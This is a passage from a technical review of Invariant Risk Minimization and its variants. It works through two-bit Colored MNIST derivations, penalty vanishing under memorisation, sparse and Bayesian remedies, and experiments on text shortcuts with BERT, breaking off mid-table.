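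| Predictor | a | b | Digit coefficient | Colour coefficient | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.159 | 0.38 |
| Mirror image | 0.294 | 0.956 | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.341 | 0.12 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

Scalar IRM selects the mixture of digit and colour because its training loss is lower (0.159 against 0.180). Its colour coefficient is about a third larger than ERM's, and its test loss is the highest of the three methods. Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but their ERM predictor gives 0.30. The ranking is the same with either figure. The scalar equations have more solutions when predictors need not be odd, but none of these has a lower training loss.

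Comparing the predictor's outputs with the correct values shows how the errors cancel. When the bits agree, the average of label times digit is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second, so the predictor's output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When they differ, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so its output of 0.294 is too low. The small error on the common case offsets the larger error on the rarer one. In the test environment, both errors are much larger. When the bits agree there, the label is equally likely to match the digit or not, so the correct value is 0, but the predictor still outputs 0.956. When they differ, the correct value is 0.976, but it still outputs 0.294. These two errors also cancel exactly, so the scalar penalty in the test environment is zero.

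In ERM, full IRM and scalar IRM, a and b are both positive, so the sign of the output always follows the digit. All three methods therefore classify 90% of the test examples correctly. The damage is to the confidence of the predictions, so a later experiment that reports only accuracy would not detect it.

The example also depends on how reliable the digit is. For a digit error α, the same derivation gives the mixed solutions a digit coefficient of 1/(2(1−2α)) and a colour coefficient whose square is

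1/2 − 1/(4(1−2α)²).

When α exceeds 0.1464, this is negative and the mixed solutions disappear. Kamath and colleagues derive the same threshold. The original Colored MNIST has a digit error of 0.25, above this threshold, so with squared loss its two-bit version has only the zero and correct solutions. IRMv1's early success on that test is therefore compatible with this failure.

Mixed solutions also arise when inputs are not limited to two values. Huh and Baidya construct a linear regression with one invariant and one shortcut feature, each a direction on a circle. The equations for the two environments describe ellipses that cross at four points: zero, the correct predictor and two mixtures. One mixture has a lower training loss than the correct predictor. In the three-variable example of 2019, the corresponding ellipses meet only at zero and the correct predictor. Huh and Baidya also tried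 a weaker constraint, which requires the derivative to be equal in the two environments but not necessarily zero, and a mixture still had the lowest training loss.

### More environments of the same kind

Adding environments, the usual remedy when IRM has too many solutions, does not help here. A third environment with β = 0.4, or any further environment with a different β, imposes an equation that the mixed predictors already satisfy. The linear theorems discussed earlier, by contrast, all depend on the number of environments.

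This does not contradict the 2019 theorem on linear models, even though an odd predictor of two bits is linear, because these environments never meet the theorem's variety requirement. With two inputs and a single output feature, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε] would have to span two dimensions for every non-zero x. When x is the difference between the mixed and the correct coefficients, (−0.175, 0.331), the vectors from all values of β lie on one line through the origin. Such failures are vanishingly rare among all possible environments, but the two-bit family is one of them, and it is about the simplest possible model of a shortcut. A result that holds for almost all environments is not very reassuring if the natural ones are the exceptions.

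New environments can still help in two ways. One is by changing which predictor has the lower loss. The mixed predictor has a lower loss than the correct one only while the average colour error in training is below about 0.29. (Above about 0.71, its mirror image has the lower loss.) If the training data also included an environment with β = 0.9, the average would rise to 0.45. The mixed predictor would still satisfy the penalty, but scalar IRM would select the correct predictor because its loss would be lower.

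The other way is to vary something besides β. Suppose that in a third environment the colour is wrong in 20% of cases when the digit is right and in 40% when the digit is wrong. The digit's relation to the label is unchanged, so the digit is still invariant. But the mixed predictor's errors no longer cancel, so it fails the test. Among odd predictors, only the zero predictor and the correct one pass in all three environments if these two error rates vary independently across them.

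Adding a second constraint can exclude the mixed predictor, as a new environment can. The mixed predictor's loss is 0.151 in one training environment and 0.167 in the other, so also requiring equal losses would exclude it. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that adding a second constraint to the two-bit example leaves only the two fully invariant predictors. With the scalar penalty alone, the mixed predictor remains among the solutions that satisfy the penalty exactly, whatever the value of λ.

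### Logistic loss

Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, so it matters whether the failure is an accident of squared error. Kamath and colleagues treat this case in an appendix. The scalar condition is again a straight line in β, and for a digit error α it splits into two equations:

(1−α)·a/(1+eᵃ) = α·b/(1+e⁻ᵇ),

and the same equation with a and b exchanged. The correct predictor has a = b = ln((1−α)/α), which is the log-odds that the digit is right.

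These equations also have mixed solutions, but only if the digit error is below about 0.083, compared with 0.146 for squared loss. The main example, with a digit error of 0.1, therefore has none. With a digit error of 0.05, there is one at a = 4.98 and b = 0.90, whereas the correct value for both is 2.94. With the same colour errors as before, this solution has a training loss of 0.18, against 0.20 for the correct predictor, so scalar IRM selects it. When the colour reverses, its loss is 0.52, compared with 0.34 for ERM and 0.20 for the correct predictor.

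So the failure still occurs after the change of loss, but over a narrower range. With both losses, it occurs when the invariant feature is reliable, contrary to what one might expect. Scalar IRM fails when the digit predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, but not when it does so 75% of the time.

### Neural networks

An exact solution of two equations may not carry over to a network trained on images, so Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits across 100 random settings. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in a standard network, which receives the coloured image as a whole, but clearly worse in a network that receives the digit and the colour separately. The gap was largest when they also made colour the invariant feature and the digit the shortcut, and it was smaller under logistic loss.

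These results give only qualified support. The split network is closer to the two-bit model, so the experiment confirms that gradient training can reach the bad solution when the architecture makes it easy to represent. For the standard network, the experiment shows only that IRMv1 brought no benefit, which could have other causes, such as poor optimisation.

Huh and Baidya's comparison is sharper because they report loss as well as accuracy. In their second version of Colored MNIST, the digit predicts the label more reliably than in the original, and the colour errors are 0% and 20% in training and 90% at test. They trained IRMv1 in two ways. The usual penalty method adds the squared derivative to the loss with a growing weight. The augmented Lagrangian method also adds a correction term for each environment and updates it during training, so that the derivative can approach zero without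 an extreme weight. They trained the reference network on data in which colour had no relation to the label.

| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.13 | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.47 | 91% |
| Reference network | 0.22 | 0.24 | 94% |

The penalty method often drove the network to output zero for every image, which gives a loss of 0.69 everywhere. With the augmented Lagrangian, IRMv1 nearly matches the reference in the last column, but its test loss is almost twice the reference's and nearly three times its own training loss. A predictor that ignored colour would have about the same loss in training and testing.

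The stated digit error in this experiment is 10%, for which the two-bit equations have no mixed solution under logistic loss. However, a network that ignores colour could not reach 94% test accuracy with that much error. An error of about 5% fits the reference network's accuracy and loss much better. At 5%, the exact scalar solution has a training loss of 0.12 and a test loss of 0.52, close to IRMv1's 0.17 and 0.47. This match suggests that the two-bit example may be relevant to trained networks, but it does not prove that the network found this particular solution, since any partial use of colour would produce a similar gap between training and test loss.

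In this experiment, IRMv1 did better than ERM on both measures at test time, once the optimiser was good enough. Scalar IRM can do worse than ERM, as the two-bit theory predicts and the split networks of Kamath and colleagues confirm, but this is not a general rule for networks.

### A penalty based on the Gram matrix

In deriving IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues not only fixed the classifier but also penalised violation of the normal equations rather than the distance between classifiers, to avoid a matrix inverse. Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, argue that this choice of penalty also fails to exclude non-invariant features.

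Let G = E[ΦΦᵀ] be the Gram matrix of the features in one environment, which records how large the features are and how they vary together. Let wₑ be the best linear classifier there. For squared loss, three candidate penalties differ only in the power of G:

- ‖w − wₑ‖², the plain distance, which jumps at the correct answer in the three-variable example;
- ‖G(w − wₑ)‖², which is the IRMv1 penalty up to a constant factor;
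- ‖G^½(w − wₑ)‖², which Khezeli and colleagues propose and call IRMv2.

The third is exactly the loss that the shared classifier w adds in that environment compared with the environment's own best classifier. The IRMv1 penalty lies between this extra loss times the smallest eigenvalue of G and the extra loss times the largest, again up to a constant. If some feature is nearly always zero, the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, and the penalty can be too, even where the classifiers disagree completely.

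Khezeli and colleagues use Rosenfeld and colleagues' counterexample, which places balls around the training means, with p bounding the share of training data outside them. They prove that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of G grows at least in proportion to 1/p. The extra loss shrinks only as fast as p, whereas the IRMv1 penalty shrinks as fast as p². The bad predictor's saving in training loss also shrinks as fast as p, so a fixed weight on the new penalty could cancel that saving.

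This helps little in practice because, when p is as small as in the earlier numerical example, no realistic dataset contains a data point from which to estimate the extra loss.

IRMv2 also replaces the fixed classifier with the least-squares classifier for the pooled data, recomputed at every step. Shrinking the features no longer lowers the penalty, because the extra loss does not depend on their scale. But the change does not remove the gap between full and scalar IRM. In the two-bit example, the feature map can output the single feature 0.625 × digit + 0.331 × colour. The best linear classifier on that feature is 1 in both environments, so w equals wₑ and the new penalty is zero. This failure comes from requiring the classifier to be linear, which IRMv2 still does.

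The same example exposes an error in the guarantee given by Khezeli and colleagues. They state that, in a linear model with more environments than shortcut features and a condition on variety, any invariant linear predictor either ignores the shortcut features or is zero. The theorem concerns Gaussian features, but squared loss depends only on means and covariances, so Gaussian features with the same means and variances as the two bits behave identically. The example has two environments and one shortcut feature and meets the variety condition, but the mixture is invariant in the theorem's sense and uses the shortcut. The proof relies on a certain matrix differing between environments, and in this family it is the same in all of them.

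Khezeli and colleagues tested IRMv2 on a set of small linear problems, with mixed results. They report that it was the only method to succeed on a problem modelled on cows and camels, with error rates of 45%, 35% and 23% in the three environments, against 43%, 50% and 42% for ERM. But the reference model, trained on data without the shortcut, had error rates of 42%, 50% and 42%. A method that had only removed the shortcut should not beat the reference by so much in two of the environments, so it is unclear what the improvement measures. On another problem, IRMv1 had an error rate of 22%, IRMv2 about 47% and the reference 1%.

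They found no method significantly better than the others on image benchmarks when they chose settings using data from the training environments. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, IRMv2 scored 82.6%, ERM 81.1% and IRMv1 78.6%. On Colored MNIST with reversed colour, all three scored about 10%. When they chose settings using the test environment instead, IRMv1 rose to 63.3%, IRMv2 to 20.9% and ERM to 12.4%.

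## The view that large networks make the penalty vanish by fitting the training data

The failures described so far would persist with unlimited data. Another criticism applies to large networks trained on limited data. IRMv1 penalises a gradient of the training loss. A network that fits every training label has almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient, so the penalty is close to zero whatever features the network uses.

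### Why the penalty vanishes

The effect is easy to calculate for logistic loss. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the margin m of an example is its label times the network's output, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. Apart from its sign, the derivative that IRMv1 squares is then the average of m/(1+eᵐ) over the environment's examples. The last column below shows the penalty times 100,000, the effective λ in the original sample code, when every example has the same margin.

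| Margin m | m/(1+eᵐ) | Penalty × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 | 0.0000000002 |

Misclassified examples have negative margins, so their derivatives have the opposite sign (1.76 at m = −2). A network that makes confident mistakes can therefore have a zero penalty only if the derivatives from its right and wrong answers cancel in every environment. This is how the penalty detects reliance on colour in Colored MNIST. If a predictor uses only colour, with the confidence that best fits the pooled data, its average derivative is 0.087 in the environment with 20% colour errors and −0.087 in the one with 10%, which gives a penalty of 0.0075 in each. A network that fits every label with a margin of 10 has no mistakes to offset, and its penalty is about 36,000 times smaller.

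The contribution m/(1+eᵐ) peaks at a margin of about 1.28. Beyond that point, raising the margins lowers both the loss and the penalty, so the penalty no longer counteracts fitting the training data.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result that any model with zero training loss in every environment solves both full IRM and IRMv1. Losses cannot be negative, so no other classifier could do better, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. This argument covers full IRM too, so an unrestricted classifier would not help. Logistic loss never reaches zero, but the bound that Yoshida and Slavakis proved covers small losses as well. The theorem doesn't imply that the network uses the shortcut, because a network that recognises digits and memorises the exceptions is an equally good solution, though the penalty does not favour it.

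A network can make the penalty vanish without fitting all the training data. If the colour-only predictor memorises half of the images that colour misclassifies in the environment with 20% colour errors, it is right 90% of the time in both environments. With outputs of ±2.2, its penalty is zero and its average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.56 for the best predictor based on the digit, so its IRMv1 objective is lower at any λ. With 10,000 training images split evenly between the environments, the network needs to memorise only 500 images.

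### How this differs from the other failures

A network can make the penalty vanish by memorising the training data only if there are few enough examples. With unlimited data from Colored MNIST, random label noise would keep the average training loss of any predictor based on digit and colour above about 0.35, and relying on colour would again incur a penalty. A shortcut that always works in every training environment would still go unpenalised, but the data would contain no evidence against it.

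By contrast, the ball construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues and the mixed predictor in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* have a penalty at or near zero on the full training distribution. Computing the penalty on new examples from the training environments can therefore distinguish these failures from memorisation. Suppose a network has memorised its training set but predicts from colour on new images, with outputs of ±10. On the new images, its derivative is about 2 in one environment and 1 in the other, so the penalty rises from nearly zero to about 4 and 1. For the ball construction and the mixed predictor, the penalty would stay at or near zero.

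Lin and colleagues also argue that their assumptions are easier to check than those behind the ball construction, because the training loss shows whether a network has fitted its training set.

### Less data and wider networks

Lin and colleagues trained small networks on Colored MNIST with ordinary ERM and measured an invariance penalty without applying it. (The caption of their plot names REx, a method that penalises differences in loss between environments.) They also measured the share of test images for which changing the colour could change the prediction. Both measures rose early, as the network learned colour. The penalty then fell to zero as the network memorised the data, while 60–70% of predictions remained sensitive to colour. The penalty fell sooner in wider networks and with less data. When they applied IRMv1 and two related penalties during training, the penalties again fell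 to zero, with 20–40% of predictions still sensitive to colour.

They then varied the number of training images, keeping the width of the hidden layers at 390. The last column is for ERM on images without the colour shortcut.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | ERM without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80% | 67.45% | 69.97% | 72.45% |
| 20,000 | 13.58% | 58.67% | 67.02% | 69.45% |
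| 10,000 | 18.20% | 35.60% | 66.40% | 66.99% |
| 5,000 | 21.04% | 26.19% | 60.01% | 64.15% |

With 50,000 images, IRMv1 comes within five points of the network that has no shortcut to learn. With 5,000, it is only about five points better than ERM. The last column falls much less, so having fewer images to learn the digits from explains little of IRMv1's drop.

Small samples can also hurt IRMv1 without any memorising. In a linear regression with two invariant and two shortcut inputs, IRMv1's squared error at test rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500, while a model trained without the shortcut inputs stayed near 1. Four coefficients cannot memorise 500 noisy labels, so the likelier cause is sampling noise in the penalty, which may also explain some of the decline on Colored MNIST.

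As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose Bayesian IRM, which replaces the single best classifier on top of the features with a probability distribution over classifiers. This distribution stays wide when examples are few. The method estimates one distribution from each environment's data and another from the pooled data. The penalty is how much better an environment's own distribution fits its data than the pooled one does. If the features are invariant, the two distributions nearly coincide. To save computation, the method approximates each environment's distribution by taking a single gradient step from the pooled one. Training takes 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 for the small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, a standard image network with over ten million parameters.

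The gains are large when data are scarce, but no theorem guarantees them. Lin and colleagues prove that the new penalty goes to zero for invariant features as the data grow, but they don't prove that it stays above zero for shortcut features. The distribution is also only over the classifier, not the earlier layers. If those layers memorise the labels and encode them in the features, both distributions fit the training data perfectly and this penalty vanishes too.

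### When fitting the data forces the use of the shortcut

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some high-dimensional problems, no training method can reliably find a model that fits the training data and ignores the shortcut, even with linear classifiers. In these problems, a better training method can't reliably make up for a penalty that is the same for every network that fits the training data.

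In their setting an input x has d coordinates. Given the label y, which is +1 or −1, x is Gaussian with mean y·(μ_c + θμ_s) and variance σ² in each coordinate. The core direction μ_c is the same everywhere. The shortcut direction μ_s is perpendicular to it, and each environment has its own θ between −1 and 1. The learner has N₁ examples with θ = 1 and N₂ examples with θ = θ₂, and there are more coordinates than examples. The quantity of interest is the robust error, meaning the error rate at the worst θ. A classifier w separates the data with margin γ if

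y·⟨w, x⟩ > γ·‖w‖·σ√d

for every training example.

The theorem covers any sample sizes above 65, any γ up to 1/(4√N), where N is the total number of examples, and any θ₂ that is not too negative. For each such choice, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension such that, with at least 99% probability in each case:

- the plain average of y·x over the training data separates those data;
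- a two-stage method, which does not try to fit every example, has a robust error below any target fixed in advance;
- any classifier that a method learns from the data, and that separates them with margin γ, has a robust error of at least 1/2.

At least one invariant classifier fits the training data, since μ_c separates them. But the theorem draws both directions at random, and μ_c cannot be identified from the data because many other classifiers fit equally well.

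The proof relies on geometry in high dimensions. Any part of w outside the span of the training inputs is almost perpendicular to both μ_c and μ_s, so it has practically no effect on new predictions, and w can be treated as a weighted sum of the training examples. These examples are almost perpendicular to one another because noise dominates them, so w can fit an example with a clear margin only by giving it a positive weight. Every example with θ = 1 then adds some μ_s to w. If θ₂ = 0, nothing in the other environment can cancel this, so fitting the first environment makes w use the shortcut. If w is aligned with μ_s at least as much as with μ_c, the shortcut cancels the core signal at some θ between −1 and 1, and the classifier does no better than guessing at that θ.

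The theorem is an existence result with fairly demanding conditions. In general, the shortcut must be stronger than the core signal, by a factor that grows as γ shrinks. With equal sample sizes, θ₂ may not fall below about −0.01, so the theorem does not cover two equally large environments in which the shortcut clearly reverses. If the second environment is much smaller, any θ₂ is allowed and the two signals can be similar in strength, but the theorem's constants then require the first environment to be more than 4,600 times as large as the second.

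These constants seem pessimistic. Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 and 100 examples and θ equal to 1 and 0. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods had much better robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew past about 100, the invariance methods began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage shrank, until IRMv1 practically coincided with ERM. An appendix explains this by showing that, for linear models on separable data with a vanishing penalty on the size of the coefficients, IRMv1 approaches the classifier with the largest possible margin, which is the kind of classifier the theorem applies to.

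The two-stage method avoids the problem by imposing invariance on a model too small to memorise anything. It uses half of the data to train one classifier per environment, each of which may overfit. On the other half it learns only two weights for combining these classifiers, under the constraint that the average output for positive examples must be the same in both environments. Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, the two classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. The constraint selects the combination that subtracts half of the first from the second, which removes the shortcut term μ_s and leaves 0.5μ_c.

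### Sparse networks

Another way to prevent memorising is to limit the network itself. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) starts from linear regression with many inputs, most of them shortcuts or pure noise. If the inputs outnumber the training examples, a model that uses all of them has zero loss and zero penalty. If the shortcut and noise inputs alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero on both without any invariant input. This holds however the environments differ.

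Their remedy is to cap the number of inputs the model may use. They state that if the cap equals the number of invariant inputs, the correct set has the lowest objective once the sample size exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the total number of inputs. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the proof mixes up sample and population quantities. Their corrected version keeps the logarithm but adds a factor polynomial in the number of invariant inputs. Both guarantees assume a search through every set of inputs within the cap.

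For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues learn which individual weights to switch off while training with the IRMv1 penalty. They varied the width of the hidden layers on Colored MNIST with 50,000 images:

| Width | IRMv1 | Sparse IRM | Sparse ERM | ERM without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 59.80% | 63.49% | 15.03% | 72.62% |
| 160 | 68.50% | 69.95% | 20.22% | 72.94% |
| 390 | 63.24% | 72.48% | 23.42% | 73.01% |
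| 640 | 60.21% | 73.61% | 23.51% | 74.52% |

IRMv1 performs best at a width of 160 and gets worse in wider networks, while Sparse IRM keeps improving. With 20,000 images, IRMv1 loses 27 points between widths 160 and 640. Sparsity without the penalty achieves very little, so both are needed. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to read the colour from the learned features. It succeeded 89% of the time with IRMv1's features but only 50% with Sparse IRM's, which is no better than chance.

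Sparse IRM clearly helps on these tests, but it is less clear that it does so by preventing memorisation. Du and Banerjee point out that it leaves the last layer dense, so it does not select features as the theory assumes. Their own method keeps only the largest coefficients in the last layer after each step. On CIFAR photographs paired with MNIST digits, where the digit is the shortcut, ResNet-18 scored 44.9% with ERM, 52.9% with IRMv1, 57.3% with Sparse IRM and 62.4% with Du and Banerjee's method, compared with 77.9% without the shortcut. The sparse methods set only 12% of the weights to zero in these runs, which would do little to stop a network of this size from memorising.

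Du and Banerjee's results on a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST are even harder to reconcile with the memorising account. IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 58.9% at test. Zhou and colleagues' sparse network fitted the training data far more closely, at 92.2%, and still did better at test, at 65.2%. A close fit may let the penalty vanish, but it evidently does not determine how much a network relies on colour.

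### Label noise, weight decay and early stopping

Label noise makes memorising visible. In Colored MNIST, no combination of digit and colour predicts more than 85% of the training labels, so any network with a higher training accuracy must have memorised some examples. With plenty of data, noise prevents the loss from reaching zero, which keeps the penalty active, but with little data it gives a large network more to memorise. Without noise, a network can reach zero loss without memorising, by recognising the digit, but the penalty then vanishes for both good and bad solutions.

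Lin and colleagues tested whether ordinary measures against overfitting are enough, using 10,000 images. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had this effect on IRMv1:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.21% | 21.84% |
| 0.001 (default) | 86.39% | 35.60% |
| 0.01 | 65.29% | 49.78% |
| 0.1 | 50.47% | 50.44% |

Strong weight decay raises test accuracy only to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve with two classes. It reduces the network's reliance on colour but doesn't get it to use the digit instead. Early stopping raised test accuracy from 35.60% to 41.92% at the default setting and from 49.78% to 50.69% with ten times the weight decay. Lin and colleagues observed that the network learns colour before the digit. This may explain why early stopping helps so little, since it can leave the network having learned little besides colour.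 Bayesian IRM reached a test accuracy of 66.40% on the same data, with a training accuracy of 66.67%.

### Frozen features

Many practitioners now keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a small predictor on its features. This reduces the capacity for memorising, but not always by enough. Wald and colleagues tested this approach on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They turned the 512 frozen features of a ResNet-18 into between 50 and 2,500 random combinations and trained a logistic regression on these. They used a fairness penalty rather than IRMv1, meant to close the gap between the two backgrounds in the share of waterbirds that the classifier misses. The penalty narrowed this gap until there were about 1,000 combinations, when the regression could fit all the training data and the penalty stopped working. The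 two-stage method narrowed the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of combinations.

So freezing the network helps only if the remaining trainable part cannot fit the labels, which can be checked from the training accuracy. The penalty can still have a large effect on top of a pretrained network, as Bai and colleagues showed on Colored MNIST with frozen CLIP features.

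## The view that the penalty works when the environments expose the shortcut

The IRMv1 penalty can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to the label differs between training environments, and it can improve on ERM only if ERM relies on that shortcut. Defenders of IRM argue that many reported failures come from tests that lack one of these conditions. Equal performance by IRM and ERM in such a test is weak evidence against the penalty.

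### Which shifts favour IRM

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how many examples the two methods need under different kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between environments, but the probability of each label given the whole input does not. ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor as the data grow, and it is the right one. To come within ν of the lowest possible loss with probability 1 − δ, ERM needs at most

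(8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ)

examples, where H is the number of candidate predictors and L bounds the loss. For a large H, the bound for IRM is the same except for a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, that is about 4% more data.

The comparison changes when the shortcut is an effect of the label, as colour is in Colored MNIST, or when a hidden factor influences both. ERM then keeps using the shortcut even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's coefficients come within √ε of the right ones after

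(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ)

examples, where L′ bounds the derivative in the penalty and ε sets how large a penalty the method tolerates. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as much data. The proof covers linear and polynomial models and requires varied environments: at least as many as there are inputs in the linear case, and on the order of nᵖ for a polynomial of degree p in n inputs. Ahuja and colleagues leave non-linear scrambling of the features to future work.

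They also trained small networks on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the original version, the training environments have colour errors of 10% and 20%. The table gives error rates on test data in which the colour relation reverses.

| Origin of the shortcut | ERM, 5,000 examples | IRMv1, 5,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRMv1, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 23.9% | 28.9% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
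| Label determines colour | 75.2% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 67.9% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Mixture of the last two | 62.9% | 61.1% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

With 60,000 examples the pattern matches the theory. With 5,000, IRMv1 has practically no advantage anywhere, which fits the evidence that networks memorise small training sets. The result for the hidden common cause is also poor compared with the 25% error that the digit alone would give. In that version, colour is correlated with whether the label was flipped. Colour alone carries no information about the label, but colour and digit together predict it quite reliably, so the network has to unlearn a combination rather than a single feature. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that removing shortcuts of this kind may require more data.

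They also conjecture, in an invented conversation between two students in the appendix, that IRM helps only if the features worth keeping overlap between environments. If one environment contains photographs of birds and the other contains sketches, even the right features may take entirely different values in the two, leaving nothing to compare. In the same conversation, they suggest two possible reasons why IRM fails to beat ERM on broad image benchmarks. The features may not overlap between environments, and the shift may be close to covariate shift because people labelled the images by looking at them.

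The overlap condition makes the defence more plausible but narrower. Useful environments must differ in the shortcut and resemble each other in everything that matters. Data collected for other purposes may not meet both requirements.

### How far the environments must differ

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured how the gap between training environments affects IRMv1. They kept the average colour error in Colored MNIST at 20% and varied the gap between the two environments. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the two environments differed. Its accuracy rose above chance at a gap of 0.05 and approached the 70.6% accuracy of a greyscale network as the gap widened.

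This is partly because the penalty for the best-fitting predictor based on colour alone grows with the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.05 produces a quarter of the penalty that a gap of 0.1 does.

In a second experiment, Choe and colleagues fixed the colour gap at 0.1 and also let the digit's reliability differ between environments. IRMv1 reached 70.4% accuracy when the digit's error rates differed by 0.05. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the digit varied as much as the colour, and approached ERM's as the digit varied even more. The penalty evidently favours whichever feature is more stable, so it favours the shortcut when the intended feature varies more.

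Their results also include a failure that the defence does not easily explain. Without label noise, the digit predicts the label perfectly. In this setting, ERM scored 92.7% on reversed colours and IRMv1 scored 91.0%, despite training for 20 times the usual number of steps. A greyscale network scored 97.9%, so using colour lowered ERM's accuracy by about five points. IRMv1 recovered none of this loss, even though colour's error rate differed by 0.1 between environments. Choe and colleagues suggest that this difference was too small relative to such a strong digit signal. The vanishing penalty may also explain the result, since IRMv1 classified 98.3% of the training images correctly.

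Choe and colleagues then applied the test to text, using sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark, which contradicted the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test time. They also flipped a quarter of the labels. A small network on averaged word vectors scored 30.4% with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1, almost the same as a model trained without the added punctuation (61.5%). However, they chose the weight and other settings by the lowest accuracy across three test sets, one of which had the reversed punctuation. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable weight exists, but it doesn't show that someone could find it without test data.

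The division between easy and hard shifts is less clear in simulations with linear models. Van Lith (2022), in *Can Invariant Risk Minimization resist the temptation of learning spurious correlations?*, tested IRMv1 on the four kinds of shift that Ahuja and colleagues had defined. IRMv1 generally recovered the invariant relation under covariate shift and hidden common causes, especially when the environments differed widely. When the shortcut was an effect of the label, success depended strongly on the particular environments.

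### Training a whole language model

The text experiment of 2020 used a model that ignores word order. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) trained all of BERT, a pretrained language model, on natural language inference. The task is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

They started with a toy version in which each sentence was a character or two and an added character matched the label in 80% or 90% of cases. IRMv1 scored 100% when the added character always misled, and ERM scored 0%. They next put an artificial marker in front of real sentences, which matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other:

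| Share of test examples with a matching marker | ERM | IRMv1 | Model trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

When the marker always misled, IRMv1 recovered 4.3 of the 9.8 points that ERM had lost. The sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy and the marker only 80%, so relying on the marker had limited benefit for ERM. That fits the defence, but IRMv1 still left some of that reliance in place, despite a fairly wide gap between environments.

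Dranker and colleagues took their natural shortcuts from two known flaws in the datasets. In some sentence pairs, the second sentence alone reveals the label, for example because it contains a negation, and pairs that share many words tend to have the label "implies". They built the environments artificially by training a model given only the shortcut, separating the examples it got right from those it got wrong, and sampling from the two groups so that the shortcut was right 70% or 90% of the time. Grunenwald and colleagues report that the same study also tested naturally occurring genres of text and found limited benefit, but the study's main experiments include no such test.

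On examples where the giveaway sentences misled, accuracy rose from 62.6% with ERM to 65.1% with IRMv1. For shared words, the F1 score, which averages performance over the classes, rose from 62.7% to 64.1%. Both gains are about as large as the variation between runs. IRMv1 lost six points where the giveaway was right, and nearly two on examples without it. It also did not improve results on two outside test sets built to expose such shortcuts.

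IRMv1's results improved when more examples contained the shortcut. With small training sets, ERM outperformed IRMv1 on both natural shortcuts, and some IRMv1 runs fell to near-chance accuracy. The test data may explain part of the shortfall, because annotators agreed less often on examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label.

### Three origins of a shortcut

The clearest support for the defence comes from the November 2026 experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues. They created shortcuts in three ways:

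- **Label-generated:** they inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words throughout a text. It matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported that variable in 1% of the texts in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection bias:** they inserted nothing but chose texts so that an existing property, such as length, fitted the label in 70% or 90% of cases.

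At test time each relation reversed completely. The tasks were to recognise helpful book reviews on Amazon, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. A frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, turned each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRMv1 trained only a linear layer on top, and λ was 100. The last column gives the change in accuracy on new texts that resemble the training data.

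| Shortcut | Task | ERM, reversed | IRMv1, reversed | IRMv1 minus ERM, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 11.7% | 67.2% | −5.6 |
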